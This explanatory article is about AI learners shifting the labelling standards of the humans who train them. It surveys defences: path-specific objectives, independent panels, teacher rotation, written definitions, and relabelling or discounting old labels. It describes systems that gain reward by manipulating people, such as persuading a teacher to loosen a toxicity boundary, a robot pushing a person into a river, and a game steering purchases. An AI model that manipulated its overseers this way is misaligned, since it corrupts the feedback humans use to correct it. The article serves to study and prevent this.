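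A learner can raise the teacher's approval either by improving its answers or by changing the teacher's standard. In a causal diagram, the first route runs directly from the learner's action to the teacher's approval, and the second passes through the standard. A path-specific objective counts only the first route.

To calculate it, the developer picks a default action, ā, and works out what the teacher's standard would be after that action. The learner then chooses the action a that maximises

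U(a, Z(ā)) instead of U(a, Z(a)),

where Z is the teacher's standard after an action and U is the resulting approval. In the toxicity example, suppose the teacher starts at 40, the learner starts at 70, and the default action leaves the teacher at 40.

| Learner's action | Agreement under the ordinary objective | Agreement under the path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the teacher to move to 60 | 90% | 70% |
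| Move its own boundary to 50 | 90% | 90% |

The ordinary objective rewards the two actions equally. Under the path-specific one, persuading the teacher gains nothing.

In the researchers' example, a robot's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot would have to push them into a river to get past. An ordinary robot pushes the person. A robot with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it goes the long way.

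If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the second robot takes the short way, even if it knocked them in by accident. Such accidents sometimes happened when the researchers made 10% of the robot's actions random. A learner that updates its baseline in the same way could accidentally shift a teacher's standard, then treat the new standard as given.

To use this method, the designer must decide which parts of the person are delicate, draw the causal diagram correctly, and observe the person's standard at least partly. The designer also needs a baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options: simulating what would happen under a trusted system, applying a rule for how the standard usually changes, or holding the standard at a fixed value such as its starting point. Beyond a single step, even experiments can't establish the path-specific effect without further assumptions,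 although a simulation can calculate it.

The researchers tested all three baselines in a simulated recommender system in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Each baseline reduced the drift in users' preferences but did not eliminate it. None caused much loss of accuracy or added more than 15% to the training time.

### Why people may change anyway

Removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't remove its effect on them. In the recommender simulation, even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender caused more, because it showed people the same topics more often.

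Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already meet influences from many directions. Other judgements may be less stable. In Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment, the neural network was not rewarded for changing anyone's judgements, yet people's own first answers still moved towards its bias.

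*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes another way the method can fail. A mobile game matches a new player with a skilled opponent who carries an expensive sword. The player loses, decides the sword must be powerful, and buys one. To discourage such manipulation, the designer can have the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the sword had not changed. But the match also changes what the player knows about the game. If that knowledge tends to change along with the player's opinion of the sword, a system that still gains from changing the knowledge can learn to act as if it were manipulating the opinion. In a reply to the post, researchers who had developed the method agreed that influence can remain as a side effect.

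This could happen if a developer protects the teacher's toxicity boundary but not the teacher's trust in the learner. If teachers become more lenient as they trust the learner more, a learner that benefits from trust will also shift the boundary. A penalty on induced shifts, like the one Carroll and colleagues tested in their 2022 simulations, also covers side effects because it applies whether or not the system had an incentive to cause the shift.

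### A panel for the final score

All of these methods still need judges who haven't worked with the learner. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that it is "perilous" to have the people who trained a model evaluate it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in their labeling.

InstructGPT's separate labelers offer some evidence that a panel can give consistent answers without long experience of a project. They came from the same vendors as the contractors but took no screening test. Ouyang and colleagues found that they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the contractors.

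The main drawback is that the panel's labels can't go into training. If a panel judges 400 comments and the learner agrees with it on 80% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Reducing it to one point takes 6,400 comments. A few hundred labels are therefore enough to detect a 20-point gap but not a two-point gap. These figures assume independent judgements, so the result would be less precise if a few people each labelled many comments.

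Panel members who judge a chatbot's answers also see the learner's output, so after enough sessions they are no longer independent of it. The developer should replace them regularly and keep each person's early judgements to check later ones for drift.

### Rotation, exposure limits and written definitions

Rotating teachers might reduce drift by replacing each teacher before their boundary has moved far. Suppose a teacher's boundary starts at 40 and rises by two points a week. Over ten weeks it reaches 60 and averages 50. With a new teacher every two weeks, who also starts at 40, no boundary passes 44 and the average is 42.

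This calculation assumes that drift is steady, but it may not be. In Shankar and colleagues' study, people revised their criteria within a single session. If most of the change happens in the first few days, replacing teachers every two weeks will prevent little of it, because each new teacher will go through the same early change. Rotation also means training five people instead of one, and differences between their standards add noise to the labels.

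Researchers don't appear to have tested whether rotating teachers reduces induced shifts. The closest evidence comes from a recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, which included context-swapping, a method that moves recommenders between groups of users at every step. With swapping, users' preferences drifted less at first because the recommenders learned more slowly, but eventually drifted more because swapping made the recommenders more accurate. The simulated users always became more interested in what they saw, which may not be true of teachers. Even so, a short trial of rotation could give a misleadingly good result.

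A developer can also limit how many of one model's outputs each teacher sees, and mix in answers from people or other models. This too seems not to have been tested directly, and nobody knows where to set the limit. In the faces experiment, a clear drift appeared over 300 trials, while in Yakura and colleagues' guessing game a short conversation was enough to influence people's choice of words. Answers from other models add little variety if those models share the learner's bias. The limit also makes training less effective, because the most useful comparisons are usually between answers from the current learner.

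Writing definitions down is the safeguard that takes the least effort. Before the first session, teachers write down what they count as toxic, with examples of comments that qualify and comments that don't. They date every later revision and give a reason for it. In Kulesza and colleagues' experiments, people labelled more consistently when a tool helped them organise their earlier decisions, which supports part of this approach. It doesn't show that a written definition protects against a learner's influence. A teacher can leave the words "personal insult" unchanged while gradually applying them to fewer comments, so the examples matter as much as the wording.

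Dating the instructions also prevents false alarms about drift. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness while producing training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Someone who compared the two sets of labels without the dated instructions could easily conclude that the labelers had drifted.

### Tracking the teacher or freezing the teacher

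When the teacher's standard shifts despite safeguards, the developer has to decide which labels to train on. The developer can track the teacher by always using the newest labels, or freeze the teacher by keeping the standard recorded at the start.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 comments in the first week and again in the sixth, and changes two things in between. Fifty comments contain a harmless-looking phrase that the teacher now knows is a coded insult, so those labels go from acceptable to toxic. Another 80 insult politicians. After weeks with a lenient learner, the teacher has started to accept them, but the website's owner reviews the change and decides that they should still count as toxic. If the learner reproduces its training labels perfectly, the results are as follows:

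| Training labels | Mistakes on the coded phrase | Mistakes on politicians | Agreement with the teacher in week six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest (tracking) | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| First week (freezing) | 50 | 0 | 87% |
| Newest for the phrase, first week for politicians | 0 | 0 | 92% |

Tracking produces the highest agreement with the teacher but also the most mistakes, because the learner picks up the induced shift. Freezing keeps that shift out, but it also preserves the mistakes the teacher made before learning about the phrase. Training on both sets together would give the learner contradictory labels for 130 comments. The best result comes from accepting the correction about the phrase and rejecting the induced shift, which requires a separate decision about each change.

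Sometimes people have already said which standard they want to keep. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Tracking her preferences would mean following the later request, while freezing them would mean following the earlier one. A developer can ask teachers to mark the parts of their written definition that they would not want to change without discussion, which at least flags such conflicts early. It doesn't settle them, since Alice may have a good reason to change her mind.

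### Revising or discounting the old labels

If the developer accepts a new concept, the old labels that conflict with it become wrong. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) describes how to find them without rechecking every item. The method compares the old and new definitions, then uses a record of why each item got its label.

Suppose a comment is toxic if it contains a threat or a personal insult, and the teacher adds the coded phrase to the list of insults. Old comments that contain a threat are still toxic, and those without the phrase keep their labels. Only comments that contain the phrase and no threat need new labels, and a text search can find them.

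Lamaakal tested this on four datasets, including financial transactions and network traffic, by changing rules that a computer could apply. After a change, the old model was 82.7% accurate. Relabelling everything and retraining raised accuracy to 92.8% and took an average of 993 seconds. The selective method reached 92.3% in 179 seconds by reprocessing 14.7% of the records. It found 94.6% of the affected records, but this result is harder to interpret because a random selection of the same size supposedly found 71.1%, when we would expect about 14.7%.

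Most definitions of toxicity aren't rules that a computer can apply. If the developer had accepted the new view of politicians, a person would have had to judge whether each comment was an insult and whom it targeted. Lamaakal sends such cases back to annotators, starting with the most uncertain ones in the part of the data that the change affects. Relabelling only that part still saves work. Suppose 800 of 10,000 old comments might insult a politician. People labelling alone in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment took 54 seconds per item. At that rate, checking the 800 comments would take 12 hours, while checking all 10,000 would take 150.

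When the developer can't say exactly what changed, another option is to give old labels less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this in a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. A comparison made at time t counts in training at time T with weight

γ^(T − t − 1),

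where γ is between 0 and 1. With six equal weekly batches and a γ of 0.5, the newest batch has a weight of 1 and the oldest 1/32. The newest labels then supply about half of the total weight, and the first week's supply less than 2%.

Son and colleagues simulated changes in preference by switching between reward models or moving gradually from one country's survey answers to another's. When the change came late and affected most comparisons, discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. With gradual changes, the gain was about 10 points on one dataset and somewhat less on the survey answers. When preferences didn't change, discounting did no harm.

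The gain may be much smaller when a teacher shifts by a typical amount. When the researchers switched between two reward models, discounting and ordinary training performed about equally if 70% or fewer of the comparisons had changed. Moving a toxicity boundary from 40 to 60 changes the labels of only 20% of comments spread evenly across the scale. Discounting also gives less weight to old labels that are still correct, which relabelling avoids.

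More seriously, Son and colleagues treat present preferences as the right target. This makes sense if preferences changed because of new information or events in the world. If the learner caused the change, discounting only helps it track the teacher's changed preferences faster, and gives the least weight to the labels that record the original standard. A developer should therefore find the cause of a shift before choosing γ.

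### Returning to the earlier standard

If the developer rejects a change, they have to undo it in both the teacher and the learner. For the learner, the developer can use anchor items to work out when the shift happened, restore a copy from before then, and retrain it without the disputed labels. In the example above, this means removing the later labels for insults aimed at politicians and keeping the rest, including the corrections to the coded phrase.

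This is much easier if the developer has saved each definition with its labels and the matching version of the learner. In Lamaakal's test, a rule changed twice and then returned to its original form. With saved versions, the system's accuracy on the original rule was 91.5% the first time and 90.6% when the rule returned, and the system had to reprocess only 12.6% of the records.

A teacher who resumes work with the same lenient learner may drift again, so it makes sense to correct the learner first and then ask the teacher to relabel some of the disputed comments using their original definition and examples. If the teacher can't apply the old standard reliably, panel members can label comments of that type while the teacher continues with the others.

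A panel can take over the judging when the standard belongs to a website or a profession, but not when a personal assistant is supposed to follow one person's wishes. Carroll and colleagues' lock-in problem is hardest to escape in the second case, because only the person's own early judgements directly record what they wanted before the assistant influenced them. The developer therefore needs to collect enough of these judgements before training begins.
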